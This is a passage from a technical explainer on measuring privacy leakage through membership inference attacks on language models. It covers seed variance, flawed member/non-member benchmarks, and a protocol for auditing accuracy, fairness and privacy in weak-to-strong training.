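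Measuring one person's privacy risk also takes more than one training run. Hayes and colleagues trained 127 copies of a 302-million-parameter model on the same data, changing only the random seed. The attack's AUC varied little between copies, with a mean of 0.752 and a standard deviation of 0.007. But at a false positive rate of 2%, the attack's decisions for 18.4% of the members were statistically indistinguishable from coin tosses. An auditor who tested only one copy could easily have told these people that they were safe or that they were exposed, depending on the seed.

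### When the non-members are the wrong records

A membership test needs records that the model didn't train on but that otherwise resemble its training records (the members). *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a well-known benchmark that breaks this rule. Its members are Wikipedia articles from before 2017, and its non-members are articles from 2023 onwards. A simple classifier that used only the words in the articles, with no access to the language model, identified 94.7% of the members with a false positive rate of 5%. It did far better than the best attack on the benchmark, so a successful attack there is hardly evidence of a leak.

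The problem is common. *SoK* (2024), a review of membership inference for language models, found strong differences between members and non-members in all six of the datasets it examined that were assembled after a model's release. Removing duplicates can also create a difference if researchers remove them within the training data but check the non-members only against the training data, not against each other.

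For a fairer test, Wang and colleagues used public copies of Pythia models saved partway through training, and compared passages the models had already trained on with passages they had not yet reached. The training order was random, so the two groups should not differ, and classifiers without access to the model confirmed this with AUCs of 0.490 to 0.505. Six published attacks scored between 0.487 and 0.513 on models with up to 2.8 billion parameters, which is no better than guessing. However, these attacks did not train reference models, and the stronger attack that Hayes and colleagues used did beat chance in pretraining. We therefore shouldn't conclude that the models leak nothing.

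*Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) argues that evaluating any attack properly requires non-members drawn from the right distribution. Outsiders who test a finished model often can't get these, but a developer doing weak-to-strong training can obtain them by randomly setting aside part of each dataset before training.

The developer has to choose the non-members for a membership inference attack on the student after any filtering. If a filter keeps only the transfer examples whose weak labels look reliable, the discarded examples will be harder on average. Almost any model will have higher errors on them, so using them as non-members would make the attack look successful even if the student had memorised nothing. The supervisor's training set is also a poor source of non-members, because the student may have learned about those records through the weak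 labels.

### A short protocol

1. Set aside a test set with true labels and enough people from each group. Use a separate validation set to choose the strength of the safeguards.
2. Filter the supervisor's data and the transfer data, remove duplicates and add planted records. Then divide each dataset at random, train on one half and keep the other as non-members.
3. Test both pretrained models before fine-tuning. Train a model of the student's size on the transfer set with true labels or the original text.
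4. Repeat the whole procedure, including the supervisor's training, with several seeds. Report the value for each model before calculating any ratio.
5. Measure each property on the dataset below.

| Question | Dataset | What the comparison needs |
|---|---|---|
| How accurate is each model? | Test set | True labels |
| Does it satisfy demographic parity? | Test set | Group membership |
| Does it satisfy equalised odds? | Test set | Group membership and true labels |
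| Does the supervisor reveal its training records? | Supervisor's training set | The half set aside, and reference supervisors |
| Does the student reveal the transfer records? | Transfer set | The half set aside, and reference students |
| Does the student reveal the supervisor's records? | Supervisor's training set | The half set aside, and students whose supervisors trained on different records |
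| What privacy guarantee does each dataset have? | None | The $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ from each model's training |
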